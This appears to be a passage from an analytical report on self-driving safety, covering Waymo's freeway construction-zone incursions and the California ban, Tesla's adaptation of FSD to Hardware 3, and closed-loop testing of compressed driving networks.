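On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. 101 near Burlingame, on the route to San Jose. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic (a "traffic break") on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. One officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

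The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways on 11 November, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order covers driverless testing as well as the commercial service, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too, although the DMV has no authority there. It still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The DMV has set no date for lifting the ban. Waymo must first show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

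Waymo reports that over the 270 million miles to June, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. But Sataua quotes Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cautioning that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles.

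The record can be accurate and the ban justified for two further reasons. Waymo said in January 2026 that its published comparison was with human drivers on surface streets, so it gives a regulator little evidence about freeways. Waymo also said that the November incidents involved no collision or injury, so crash statistics would not include them, even though a car that keeps driving into closures could eventually hit a road worker.

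### Was the expansion premature?

Roadworks are a normal part of freeway driving, and a closure puts people on foot where there are normally none. A company with millions of supervised freeway miles had ample opportunity to notice the problem and keep its cars away from work zones until it had solved it. More than a dozen incursions in about six months of service suggest that the system was not ready for a condition it was certain to meet. The lack of injuries is weak reassurance. Even if the first 13 incursions and the three near Burlingame had all ended without harm, the chance of an injury in each could still be as high as 17%.

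In its defence, a staged release is supposed to find such problems while they are still small. Waymo began with employees, then offered the public selected trips, and stopped the service in May when a pattern appeared. City riders hardly noticed, because Waymo could close this domain and keep the rest of the service running. By contrast, in an earlier California case, the rival robotaxi company Cruise lost its permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to a California Assembly paper. The California DMV's April 2026 rules allow narrower measures, such as limits on location, speed, weather or the number of cars, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

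Both arguments have merit, but they fit different months. The launch in November 2025 is fairly easy to defend, given the years of supervised driving before it and the gradual start. A staged system should produce pauses like the one in May. The return in July is much harder to defend. By then, Waymo knew exactly which failure to look for and had changed its system to prevent it, yet the same failure came back within about three months. Waymo had replaced its software with a version it thought was better, and it evidently trusted that judgment too much. It was also the regulator that ordered the second shutdown, six days after the cars entered the Burlingame closure.

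The failure rate is harder to judge, because it depends on how many closures the cars met as well as on the number of incursions. Potter reports that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That description would be reasonable if the cars had passed 20,000 closures correctly, but not if they had passed 200.

### Deciding in advance when to close a domain

Before opening a domain, a developer should write down the conditions for opening it and the conditions for closing it again. Once the domain is open, closing it would disappoint customers and lose revenue, and each incident comes with its own explanation. A limit set beforehand makes it harder to dismiss repeated incidents as exceptions.

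Choosing the limit means trading off false alarms against slow reactions. Suppose a developer wants no more than one incursion into a work zone per million freeway miles, and checks the count after every million. The table compares three possible limits for cars that average one incursion per million miles (middle column) and cars that average five (right-hand column).

| Incursions that close the domain | Chance of closing it when the true rate is 1 | Chance of closing it when the true rate is 5 |
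|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 26% | 96% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 88% |
| 4 or more | 2% | 73% |

If an incursion could kill a road worker and a closure only sends passengers along slower streets, the developer should accept more false alarms and choose a limit of two or three. For an agent that sometimes files a document in the wrong folder, a limit of four would be enough.

The figures assume that incursions happen independently, which is doubtful for a fleet. The three cars near Burlingame presumably ran much the same software, so whatever misled one was likely to mislead the others. A software update can also give every car the same new error at once, which doesn't happen with human drivers. The developer should decide beforehand whether three cars in one closure count as one event or three. Counting them as three is safer, because each car put people at risk.

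A count is also too slow for some failures. If a developer has told a regulator that it fixed a problem, a single recurrence is strong evidence that the fix did not work and should be enough to close the domain. If Waymo had applied this rule immediately on 5 November, its cars would not have encountered the patrol cars on Interstate 280 the next day.

California already has one rule for closing an area that leaves little to judgement. Local emergency officials can send robotaxi companies an electronic message that puts an area off limits, and the companies must direct their cars out of it within two minutes, according to the California DMV. The DMV can also restrict a whole fleet whenever public safety requires, which is a vaguer standard. A regulator needs that freedom for unforeseen events. For foreseeable ones such as roadworks, it could require the company to propose a limit in its safety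 case and report its count against that limit.

A developer can also close only part of a setting. If it is worried about roadworks, it could keep its cars off freeways at night, when crews do much of their work, or put a specialist back behind the wheel. Similarly, the developer of a browsing agent could make it ask for approval again on the kind of site where an attack succeeded, and let it keep working alone elsewhere.

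The developer also needs a standard for reopening a setting, and it should depend on the situation that led the developer to suspend service there. A million uneventful freeway miles are little evidence of how the cars handle roadworks if the route planner kept them away from roadworks. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 300 encounters with road closures without an incursion to show that its cars enter fewer than 1% of them, all with the software it intends to release. Even that may be too few, because a fleet that meets 1,000 closures a week would enter ten of them at a rate of 1%. To lower the bound to one a week, the developer would need about 3,000 encounters without an incursion.

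The developer can stage some of these closures on a test track, with different arrangements of cones, signs and lights, and collect the rest on public roads with a specialist at the wheel. The specialist will take over when the car seems about to enter a closure, and the developer should count each takeover as a failure unless it can show that the car would have turned away by itself.

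## Moving driving software to older or cheaper vehicle hardware

A developer that moves its software to an older or cheaper car on familiar roads knows how often road closures and jaywalkers turn up, but it doesn't know whether the weaker car can detect them early enough, react in time and stop safely if its computer fails.

The safety of driving software depends on the vehicle's memory, reaction time, cameras, heat tolerance and backup equipment. A weakness in any of these can remove a safety property while ordinary driving stays much the same.

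### Memory and bandwidth

A driving network's weights are stored in the computer's memory. Only a small part of them fits on the processor chip, so the chip must reread most of them each time it runs the network. The memory's capacity limits the size of the network and the number of past camera frames the car can store. If it stores too few, the car may lose track of a child who walks behind a parked van and not slow down before the child comes out on the other side.

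Bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can read from memory per second, limits how often the network can run. According to WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026), Tesla announced 68 gigabytes per second for each chip in Hardware 3, the computer it installed from 2019, and the successor, AI4 (also called Hardware 4), has 224. A fault in the Hardware 3 chip reduces its actual bandwidth to an estimated 28.

Reading one gigabyte of network weights once takes at least 4.5 milliseconds at 224 gigabytes per second, 15 milliseconds at 68 and 36 milliseconds at 28. A car that handles 20 camera frames a second has 50 milliseconds per frame, enough to read about 11 gigabytes at the highest rate but only 1.4 at the lowest.

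If a vehicle's hardware has too little bandwidth, the developer can shrink the network, which may remove some rarely used driving behaviours, or run the same network less often. Running it less often preserves everything the network has learned, but the car then acts on older images.

### Reaction time and stopping distance

Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network...*, give the distance a car needs to stop as

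v²/(2a) + vL

where v is its speed, a is its deceleration and L is the delay between the camera's picture and the car's response. The first term is the braking distance, and the second is how far the car travels before it starts to brake. The table uses a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Braking distance | Total with a 0.1 s delay | Total with a 0.2 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
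| 13 m/s (29 mph) | 14.1 m | 15.4 m | 16.7 m |
| 30 m/s (67 mph) | 75.0 m | 78.0 m | 81.0 m |

The extra tenth of a second makes it harder for the car to stop for something that appears at short notice. It adds only 1.3 metres to the stopping distance in the city and 3 metres on the freeway, but the car can still be moving quite fast when it runs out of room. If a stationary truck comes into view 78 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 metres per second, a car with the shorter delay stops just in time, while one with the longer delay hits the truck at 6 metres per second, or about 13 miles per hour. The impact speed is the square root of twice the braking deceleration times the missing distance. In the city, the car with the longer delay would hit a pedestrian who steps out 15.4 metres ahead at about 9 miles per hour.

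Delay also affects steering, which the formula leaves out. If a car is turning at 20 degrees per second and each steering command takes effect 0.2 seconds after the picture it is based on, the car turns another 4 degrees in between. The command therefore corrects an error that has already changed, so the car may overshoot and then have to correct the overshoot with another late command.

Weng and Yun measured the combined effect in CARLA, a driving simulator. They tested two versions of a network that steers, accelerates and brakes using images from a single camera. They ran each version at two levels of image detail and added delays of up to 200 milliseconds. At delays up to 100 milliseconds, every combination completed at least 11 of its 12 runs and had collisions in no more than three. Collisions rose sharply at about 150 milliseconds. At 200 milliseconds, collisions occurred in 83–100%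 of runs, and no combination completed more than one run.

At city speeds, an extra 100 milliseconds adds little more than a metre to the stopping distance, so longer braking cannot account for most of this. Late steering is one likely cause. Another is less frequent decisions, because Weng and Yun also lengthened the time between decisions to match any delay of 100 milliseconds or more. At 200 milliseconds, the car made five decisions a second instead of 20 and followed each command until the next one took over. By then, the picture used to choose the command was up to 400 milliseconds old. A slow computer could well cause both problems at once, so the test is realistic, but it doesn't isolate the effect of delay.

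Twelve runs are also too few to show whether a delay of 50 milliseconds is safer than 100, because even with no collisions in 12 runs, the true collision rate could be as high as 22%. They are enough to show that 200 milliseconds is much worse. If delay made no difference, a gap at least as wide as the one between three collisions in 12 runs and ten in 12 would occur only about 1% of the time.

The delay at which driving sharply worsened was measured for one network in two simulated towns. A different car might cope with 200 milliseconds or fail at 100. A developer has to find the limit for its own car, then check the longest delays in use as well as the average. A computer that usually responds in 90 milliseconds but occasionally takes 200 could pass nearly every test drive. Weng and Yun kept the delay constant within each run and left variable delays to later work.

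### Camera detail

An older car may have lower-resolution cameras, or its developer may shrink the images to save time. Weng and Yun shrank them to three quarters of their original width and height. That leaves 56% of the pixels and reduces the computation in a network of this kind roughly in proportion.

When the software made a decision every 50 milliseconds, the smaller images significantly increased red-light violations in every combination tested. The results show almost no change in lane keeping, although the paper's conclusion reports a rise in lane violations too. With so few runs, a small rise is hard to rule out.

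Shrinking the picture affects stopping at red lights before it affects staying in the lane, because traffic lights appear much smaller to the camera. If a camera has 1,280 pixels across a 50-degree view, a traffic light lens 30 centimetres wide and 100 metres away is about four pixels wide, and shrinking the picture reduces that to three. A painted lane line 12 centimetres wide and 10 metres ahead goes from 16 pixels to 12, and the car sees a long stretch of it.

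Keeping the detail makes the computer slower, so the developer faces a trade-off. Weng and Yun compared both settings against a system that switched to the full picture within five metres of a traffic light and back to the smaller one once it was more than 15 metres away.

| Setting | Runs completed | Runs with a collision | Red lights run, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller picture, 50 ms delay | 12 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 42 |
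| Full picture, 100 ms delay | 11 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 14 |
| Full picture only near traffic lights | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 15 |

A developer who counted only completed runs would rate the smaller picture at least as highly as the others, even though the car ran about three times as many red lights with it. Counting completed runs also misses the effect of delay. When Weng and Yun raised the delay for the full picture to 150 milliseconds, the car still completed 11 of 12 runs but had collisions in seven of them.

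Switching between the two pictures worked well in this test, but the simulator gave the system the locations of the traffic lights. A real car could get those from a map. No map shows where a child will run into the road or where a tree has fallen, so a car that looks closely only at known places may miss small hazards everywhere else.

### Heat and backup equipment

A chip turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, so a network that keeps it busier makes it hotter. Once the chip reaches its temperature limit, the computer has to slow down or stop. Slowing down increases the delay, perhaps so much that the software can no longer drive properly, and if the computer stops, something else has to take control of the car.

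A developer can easily miss this problem by testing only on new cars in mild weather. An older car may have little coolant or a clogged radiator, and on a hot afternoon many cars can overheat at once. The test therefore has to cover worn cars in the hottest weather the developer plans to operate in.

Keeping a car under control when its main computer fails depends on both heat and backup equipment. In a supervised car, the driver is the backup, if the warning comes early enough. A driverless car needs a second computer that can bring it to a safe stop, along with steering and brakes that still work after a single failure.

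The same fault is therefore far more serious without a driver. If a computer overheats once in every 10,000 miles, a fleet that drives a million miles a week will have 100 such failures a week. An attentive driver can usually take over, but if the car has no driver or backup computer, nothing is controlling it. Compressing the network might make overheating rarer, but the car would still lack the backup equipment. A developer short of computing power might even be tempted to run part of the main network on the backup computer, and then one failure could disable both the main system and its backup.

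### From Tesla's promise to its admission

Tesla's Hardware 3 is the largest public example of a company adapting driving software to an older computer that was not built for it. In 2016, Tesla told buyers that every car it was making had "full self-driving hardware" (Electrek, 2026). It made the same claim about cars with Hardware 3 and charged as much as $15,000 for its driving software, Full Self-Driving (FSD).

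The newer software eventually became too demanding for the older computer. Electrek reports that Tesla gave Hardware 3 cars no major FSD update from early 2025, leaving them on version 12.6. Later that year, Tesla changed its wording about self-driving hardware in a letter to shareholders.

In April 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD". He called its memory bandwidth the "chokepoint", according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk just made an admission about Tesla*. Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) reported that the cameras were also inadequate for unsupervised driving.

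Musk was more specific at the shareholder meeting in early December. He said Tesla had designed Hardware 3 to have about a third of AI4's bandwidth, but in practice it had only an eighth because of a fault in a part of the chip that another company had designed. According to WinFuture, he did not say when Tesla had found out.

If his account is right, Tesla's published bandwidth was more than twice what the computer could deliver. A developer planning a backport should therefore measure the old computer while it runs the intended network, because it may fall short of its specification. The fault doesn't fully explain why the older cars need a supervising driver, because customers' cars with AI4, which doesn't have the fault, need one too. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said in October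 that unsupervised driving would come to customers' cars around the second quarter of 2027.

### What Tesla said about v14 Lite

On 29 June 2026, Tesla began releasing FSD v14 Lite to a small group of Hardware 3 owners, and on 21 July it released the update to the rest. Elluswamy said Tesla had distilled the behaviour of version 14 on AI4 to suit the older cars' cameras and computer. Musk put the older computer's effective bandwidth at about 15% of AI4's, slightly more than the 12.5% he gave in December.

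The update added features such as parking and reversing. According to the release notes reproduced in *Tesla releases FSD V14 Lite for Hardware 3 vehicles* (Alvarez, 2026), it should also respond better to pedestrians, traffic lights and cars cutting in, with fewer false slowdowns. Elluswamy's main claim was "significantly improved safety".

He gave no figures with that claim. He presumably meant that v14 Lite was safer than version 12.6, which it replaced. That could be true even if v14 Lite is much less safe than version 14 on AI4. Owners deciding whether to install the update need the comparison with 12.6, but anyone who wants to apply AI4's safety record to older cars needs to compare v14 Lite with version 14 on AI4.

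Tesla also had to adapt the software to different cameras, and that difference limits what a student can learn from its teacher. If the teacher brakes for a small object that its cameras show clearly but the student's cameras show only as a smudge, the student can't reliably tell that smudge from a harmless one. It may learn to ignore such smudges or to brake for harmless ones. More training on the same images won't restore the missing detail.

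### Overheating and a missed obstacle

By early August, some owners were reporting that their cars' computers overheated after the update. The software switches FSD off when the computer exceeds 90°C and keeps it off until the computer cools. Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14 Lite tied to rising HW3 computer failures, owners report* describes several readings of 96°C, along with phantom braking (braking for no visible reason) and hesitation. Four owners had contacted the site about overheating. Stumpf's *Some Owners Say Tesla's New FSD Update Is Causing Their Cars' Computers* reports other readings of up to 102°C. A few owners said their computers had failed and needed replacing.

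Nobody has established that v14 Lite caused the failures, and Tesla has not confirmed a cause. A more demanding network could plausibly make an old computer hotter, but the fault code for overheating is years older than the update, and mechanics usually trace it to low coolant, trapped air or a blocked radiator. Stumpf notes that many other owners had no trouble, and Alvarez mentions one who drove with v14 Lite for an hour and found it clearly better than the old version.

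Some computers would also fail soon after an update by chance. WinFuture cites an estimate that about 300,000 owners of Hardware 3 cars bought FSD. If 1% of their computers failed every year regardless of software, about 115 would fail in an average two-week period. Dozens of owners could then truthfully report that their computer failed just after an update, even if the update didn't cause the failure.

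Tesla could probably settle the question with its own data. For about three weeks, some Hardware 3 cars had v14 Lite while others were still waiting for it. Comparing the two groups' temperatures and fault rates during that time would separate much of the software's effect from the effects of summer and the cars' age. Comparing their crashes would be harder because the early group, according to Electrek, consisted of influencers and drivers with high safety scores, who might crash less often with any software.

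In August, an owner posted a video of a Hardware 3 car driving over a log at 32 miles per hour on a wet, foggy rural road without braking or swerving. The car was running version 14.1 Lite, which Tesla had released partly to deal with the overheating, according to Electrek's *Watch Tesla FSD v14 Lite drive over a giant log without stopping*. The owner wrote, "I should have been paying attention but the car definitely should have stopped."

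Delay alone is an unlikely explanation. If the wet road allowed a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the car needed about 28 metres to stop, and a delay of 0.2 seconds would account for less than three of those metres. A slow reaction would have made the car brake late, but this car apparently failed to detect the log or did not treat it as an obstacle. The older cameras or the smaller network may have caused this, but so may the fog, and nobody has shown what an AI4 car would have done on the same road.

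The video does show that supervision can fail as a backup. The driver was there to catch this kind of mistake, but neither the software nor the driver stopped the car.

The public evidence is a claim by Tesla, owners' reports and a few temperature readings from owners who already suspected a problem. Neither Tesla's release notes nor the press reports give separate crash or fault rates for Hardware 3 cars, so nobody outside Tesla can tell whether v14 Lite made these cars safer or more dangerous.

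Tesla was sensible to keep v14 Lite supervised, because its chief executive had already said the hardware could not do more. An automatic cut-off at 90°C is also a reasonable protection while a driver is ready to take over, but in a driverless car with no working backup, it would leave nobody in control.

### Retrofits and legal claims

A carmaker can also replace the old computer instead of fitting the software to it. Axios' *Teslas are aging like old smartphones you can't upgrade* reports that in April, Tesla offered owners a choice between a discount on a new car and an upgrade that would replace the computer, cameras and wiring. Musk suggested building "microfactories" in large cities to do the upgrades.

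By early December, Tesla had still not announced a date or price for the upgrades. On its October earnings call, the company read out nine questions from shareholders but skipped a popular one about free upgrades. At the December meeting, Musk said owners who had bought FSD could transfer it to a new Tesla and get a discount, but he didn't say how much. He did not announce a programme to replace computers.

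A suitable replacement may not exist yet either. *Tesla Scraps AI4.5 Self-Driving Chip as Memory Squeeze Bites* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a report in The Information that Tesla has cancelled AI4.5, a planned successor to AI4, because of problems with memory bandwidth. Tesla hasn't confirmed this. WinFuture mentions an earlier report that AI4.5 was the most likely candidate for upgrading Hardware 3 cars. In July, Musk said the next chip, AI5, would go first into Tesla's humanoid robot.

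Tesla has a strong financial reason to prefer a backport. Axios cites an analyst's estimate that upgrading a million cars at $3,000 to $5,000 each would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. At the same prices, upgrading only the 300,000 or so cars whose owners bought FSD would still cost $0.9 billion to $1.5 billion. A software update costs very little per car. This incentive doesn't mean that v14 Lite is unsafe, but it is a reason to want safety evidence beyond Tesla's own claims.

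Upgrading the older cars to the newer computer and cameras would leave the developer fewer differences to test and remove the hardest one, a network shrunk to fit a smaller computer. AI4's record would still not apply in full, because the older cars' brakes, steering, cooling and wear would differ from those of a new car.

Owners are meanwhile pursuing Tesla in several countries:

- In the Netherlands, organisers of a collective claim had signed up about 9,500 verified owners from 42 countries by December, compared with 7,000 in June. They want refunds for FSD and compensation for their cars' lost value.
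- In Austria, two law firms are preparing a suit for hundreds of owners, according to trend's *Tesla droht Klage in Österreich* (2026).
- In Australia, a class action was still at the stage of exchanging evidence in August, with no settlement. Levine (2025), in *Tesla Australia Self-Driving Class Action Update*, says it covers phantom braking and battery range as well as self-driving.
- In the United States, a federal appeals court ruled in October that buyers could not sue as a class over Tesla's advertising. There was no proof that all of them had seen the same statement about the hardware, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*.

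Most of these claims are about what Tesla sold, so a court could order refunds without deciding whether v14 Lite is safe. Musk's admission of a chip fault may strengthen the owners' case, since the law may treat a defective part differently from an honest miscalculation of how much computing power self-driving would need. The Australian case is the most likely to produce safety data because its complaint includes phantom braking.

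### Waymo's cheaper hardware

Waymo has also moved its driving system to cheaper hardware, but it chose the sensors and computer for the purpose. Its sixth-generation system, used in the Ojai van, has 13 cameras, down from 29. Waymo says the new cameras outperform the old ones and the system costs less.

Fewer cameras can capture as much if each one records more detail. Waymo's new cameras have 17 megapixels, and the company says it would need more cameras if each had only 5 or 8. If a 17-megapixel camera has 5,000 pixels across the 50-degree view in the earlier example, the traffic light 100 metres away covers 16 pixels instead of four. The number of cameras alone is little evidence of whether a car can read that light.

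The extra detail is useful only if the computer can process it in time. A 17-megapixel image has more than three times as many pixels as a 5-megapixel one, and a network that processed all of them would need about three times as much computation. Waymo moved more of the processing into chips of its own design. Tesla could not get the same benefit by fitting sharper cameras to Hardware 3 cars without upgrading the computer, which already has too little bandwidth.

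With fewer cameras, a vehicle risks losing more of its view when one is blocked. If 29 cameras shared a full circle equally without overlapping, mud covering one would hide about 12 degrees of the view. With 13 cameras, it would hide about 28. Waymo reduces this risk by cleaning the lenses automatically and covering the same areas with lidar and radar. A second kind of sensor can be a better backup than a second camera, since fog or glare that obscures one camera's view will probably obscure its neighbour's too. The backup is still incomplete, because lidar cannot detect whether a traffic light is red, and heavy snow can interfere with several kinds of sensor at once.

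Waymo also required validation of the new hardware under its acceptance criteria. It gave employees and their guests driverless rides in the Ojai for months before opening the van to the public in August 2026. Because Waymo owns its fleet, it could keep the older Jaguars in service in the meantime. Tesla had already sold its cars, and Axios notes that cars last about 13 years on average. Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Axios that every maker of privately owned self-driving cars will eventually have this problem.

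The evidence that Waymo's new hardware is at least as safe as the old still comes mainly from Waymo. Its published crash rates mostly describe the older cars, because its data cover 270 million driverless miles only up to June 2026, before the public could ride in the Ojai. Waymo could allow a comparison by reporting crashes and miles separately for each hardware generation, on the same types of road in the same cities.

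## Compressing a driving model and checking that it still drives

A developer that wants to run its driving network on a weaker computer usually has to compress it, as Tesla did for v14 Lite, and then check whether the smaller network still drives safely. The easiest test is to feed recorded drives to both networks and measure how closely the smaller one's steering and braking match the original's. But a recording continues the same way whatever the network outputs, so this test cannot show where the smaller network would have driven the car.

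### How small errors grow

If a compressed network points the car half a degree too far left at 13 metres per second, the car drifts about 11 centimetres sideways every second. In a test on recorded driving, the next picture still comes from the centre of the lane, where the original driver kept the car, so the network makes the same small error in every frame and scores well. On the road, each picture shows the car a little further left than the last. Many networks would correct the drift, but one whose training data seldom showed a car half a metre off centre may not, and the car drifts that far in under five seconds.

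Engineers call testing on recordings open-loop. In a closed-loop test, on a road or in a simulator, the network's actions change its next input, so each decision can shrink or enlarge an existing error. An error of one centimetre soon becomes negligible if every decision shrinks it by 10%, but grows to 1.17 metres after 50 decisions if every decision enlarges it by 10%. At 20 decisions a second, that takes 2.5 seconds.

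*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the growth to a learner's inability to get back on track after a mistake, and proves that without further assumptions the harm can rise with the square of the task's length. For example, a student that makes one wrong decision in 10,000 and never recovers from it would be off track for an average of half a decision in a drive of 100 decisions. In a drive of 1,000, it would be off track for about 48, nearly 100 times as many. If the student were tested on recordings of the same two drives, its expected number of errors would rise only tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1.

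*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially when actions are continuous, as in steering, and the learner produces smooth, predictable controls. The proof uses two systems that respond differently to the same command. Each has its own expert, and the learner sees too few demonstrations to tell which system it is controlling. Corrections that steady one system make errors grow in the other.

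These are worst cases, and a car that holds its lane well may never encounter them. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that plain copying works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. A developer with a large teacher network can also query it for the right action in any situation the student gets into. *OPTED* (2026) does this in a simulator, where the student drives and the teacher supplies the right action for the situations the student reaches.

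### What scores on recordings predict

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for driving networks tested both open-loop and closed-loop. The closed-loop results came from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes. Its driving score multiplies the percentage of a route the car completes by a penalty factor for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light.

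Across seven networks, the average distance between the planned path and the recorded one was a poor predictor of the driving score. The rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller distance always went with a higher driving score. The network with the smallest average distance, 0.73 metres, had the second-worst driving score. One reason is that a safe choice counts as an error if the recorded driver did something else, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out.

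A different open-loop score, which checks planned paths for collisions and for leaving the road, did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight networks. But this came mostly from measuring progress along the route. The collision check alone correlated at only 0.45, partly because all eight networks scored between 97.8% and 99.5% on it. The network with the best collision result came fifth in closed loop, where it lost points for driving too slowly. A developer could use such a score to discard bad candidates quickly, but not to decide whether a compressed network is safe.

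### Ten versions of one small network

In *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) tested a driving network after each stage of compression instead of only at the end. They used Gym-Duckietown, a simulator of toy cars that travel at up to 0.4 metres per second. Separate software converts the camera picture into 29 numbers, including the car's position in its lane, its speed, the distance to the stop line and the likely position of a pedestrian. The network uses those numbers to set the car's speed and rate of turn.

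The original network has two layers of 256 units and 73,986 parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers). Irfan and colleagues pruned each layer to 64 units, which left 6,210 parameters, a 91.6% reduction. The reduction is so large because most of the parameters connect the two layers, and cutting both layers to a quarter of their size leaves a sixteenth of those connections. The researchers did not compress the software that interprets the camera picture.

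Each version of the network had to perform five tasks:

- follow the lane on a small loop
- follow it on a larger loop
- avoid pedestrians crossing the larger loop
- stop at a stop sign on that loop, wait and drive on
- deal with both pedestrians and the stop sign, over a longer run

Every version drove each task eight times from the same eight starting conditions, for 400 runs in all. Irfan and colleagues set the pass criteria before they had any results. The criteria covered collisions, lane departures, missed stops, failures to restart and several other faults, and a version failed the task if it failed any one check. It also failed if it did worse than the original by more than a fixed margin.

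| Version of the network | Result |
|---|---|
| Original, 32-bit | Reference for the other nine |
| Original, converted to INT8 | Passed all five tasks |
| Pruned | Failed all five |
| Pruned, then converted to INT8 | Failed all five |
| Pruned, then distilled on situations from all five tasks | Passed all five |
| The same, then converted to 16-bit | Passed all five |
| The same, then converted to INT8 | Failed both stop-sign tasks by freezing at the line |
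| The same, then trained for INT8 | Failed both stop-sign tasks by driving through |
| Pruned, then distilled on situations from the last task only | Failed the three tasks without a stop sign |
| The same, then converted to INT8 and retrained | Failed the three tasks without a stop sign |

Pruning destroyed the network's ability to drive, and distillation brought it back, with the original network as the teacher and the pruned one as the student. Irfan and colleagues kept the teacher, the training method and the amount of training the same, and changed only the situations in which the student practised. How much the student recovered depended on those situations.

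The student that practised only on the last task completed all of its runs on both stop-sign tasks but none of its runs on plain lane following. This result is especially relevant to a developer that opens domains in stages. If the developer had tested only the last task, which looks like the hardest of the five because it combines pedestrians, a stop sign and the same large loop, it would have approved a car that could not drive around an empty loop.

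After conversion to INT8, the recovered student no longer completed the stop-sign tasks reliably. One INT8 version was made by rounding the finished network. It never ran a stop line, but it completed only three of eight runs on the first task. In the other five, it stopped about 20 centimetres short of the line and stayed there until time ran out. The other version was made with quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training so that the weights can adjust to it. It ran the stop line in four of eight runs on the first task and seven of eight on the second.

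Irfan and colleagues note that stopping and restarting require a sharp change in behaviour in response to a small change in the inputs, though they do not claim to know the mechanism. Feedback between the car's commands and its inputs could also plausibly explain the freeze. When it is time to leave, the original network presumably gives a small forward command. If rounding turns that command into zero, the car does not move, so its inputs stay almost the same and the next command is zero too. In a recording, the car would pull away whatever the network commanded, and the error would last only a few frames.

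The original network passed every task after the same INT8 conversion, so the format alone did not cause the failure. With 256 units in each layer, rounding errors in some units may cancel those in others, and the pruned network had less room for this cancellation. A developer therefore can't assume that a network that passes after pruning alone and after quantization alone will pass after both.

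### Why similar actions misled

Irfan and colleagues also measured how closely each version's actions matched the original's. The version that drove through stop lines matched more closely than the one that froze, although it was more dangerous. Judging by this measure, they would also have rejected the unpruned INT8 network, which passed every task.

Averaging a network's speed error over many moments can hide a dangerous mistake or exaggerate a harmless one. Suppose a recorded run lasts 2,700 steps and the car spends 20 of them at the stop line. A network that matches the original everywhere else but creeps forward at 0.077 metres per second when it should stand still has an average speed error of less than 0.001 metres per second. A network that drives 0.01 metres per second too slowly throughout would endanger nobody, but its average error is about 17 times as large.

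A developer could give more weight to the moments at the stop line, which would help with stop lines. But the developer would have to know beforehand which moments matter, and would still be scoring single actions. Each of the frozen car's commands of zero is harmless on its own, and the fault is that the car never stops issuing them.

### What eight runs can establish

A version that completes eight runs without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. The passes in this study therefore show that a version can do the task, but not that it does so reliably.

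The evidence for the failures is stronger. If the INT8 conversion had made no difference, a gap at least as wide as eight completed runs to three would occur in that direction only about 1% of the time. The pruned network ran the stop line in all eight runs, and chance is not a plausible explanation for that.

The results may also not apply widely, because Irfan and colleagues tested only one network, one simulator and one set of compression tools. The network has 6,210 parameters, less than a millionth as many as the largest driving models. Nobody would need to compress it, because the pruned 32-bit version already chooses an action in 19 millionths of a second, compared with 13 for the INT8 version. Larger networks may spread rounding errors differently. The study is most useful for showing that these failures can happen and that only driving revealed them.

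### Distilled models with billions of parameters

Larger networks have done better in closed loop. *Orion-Lite* (Gu, Cavagnero and Dubbelman, 2026) replaced the 7-billion-parameter language model inside the ORION driving system with a student of 0.1 billion parameters, trained on the teacher's internal signals and on recorded drives. The student scored 80.6 on Bench2Drive, compared with 77.7 for the teacher, and the whole system ran three times as fast and used 8 gigabytes of memory instead of 31. On recordings, however, the student's average path error was larger, at 0.79 metres compared with 0.68 for the teacher.

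A student can beat its teacher because the teacher's answers smooth out random quirks in the recorded data, and because a smaller network has less capacity to memorise them. Here the student completed 55.5% of the routes successfully and the teacher 54.6%, a difference of only about two routes in 220. Both passed 78.3% of the emergency-braking tests, so the student was as safe as the teacher in that skill, but neither was acceptably safe.

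*RT-VLA* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) distilled a different driving model, SimLingo, and cut the time per frame from 1,544 milliseconds to 34 by running the language part only when someone wants an explanation. The smaller student model scored 85.19, and SimLingo, its teacher, scored 85.07. The same small network scored only 34.05 when trained without a teacher, so distillation transferred most of the ability to drive.

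Two networks with the same driving score can differ in safety. A network that finishes every route scores 85 if it runs one red light on half of them, and also if it hits a pedestrian on 30% of them. Huang and colleagues report the overall score but not a count of each offence. Their examples include one student that runs a red light and another that brakes too late and hits the vehicle ahead. They also warn that the student inherits its teacher's systematic errors. A developer comparing teacher and student needs the number of red lights run, collisions and missed stops for each, because the student could commit fewer minor faults and more serious ones without its score changing.

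### Fewer bits and fewer units in larger models

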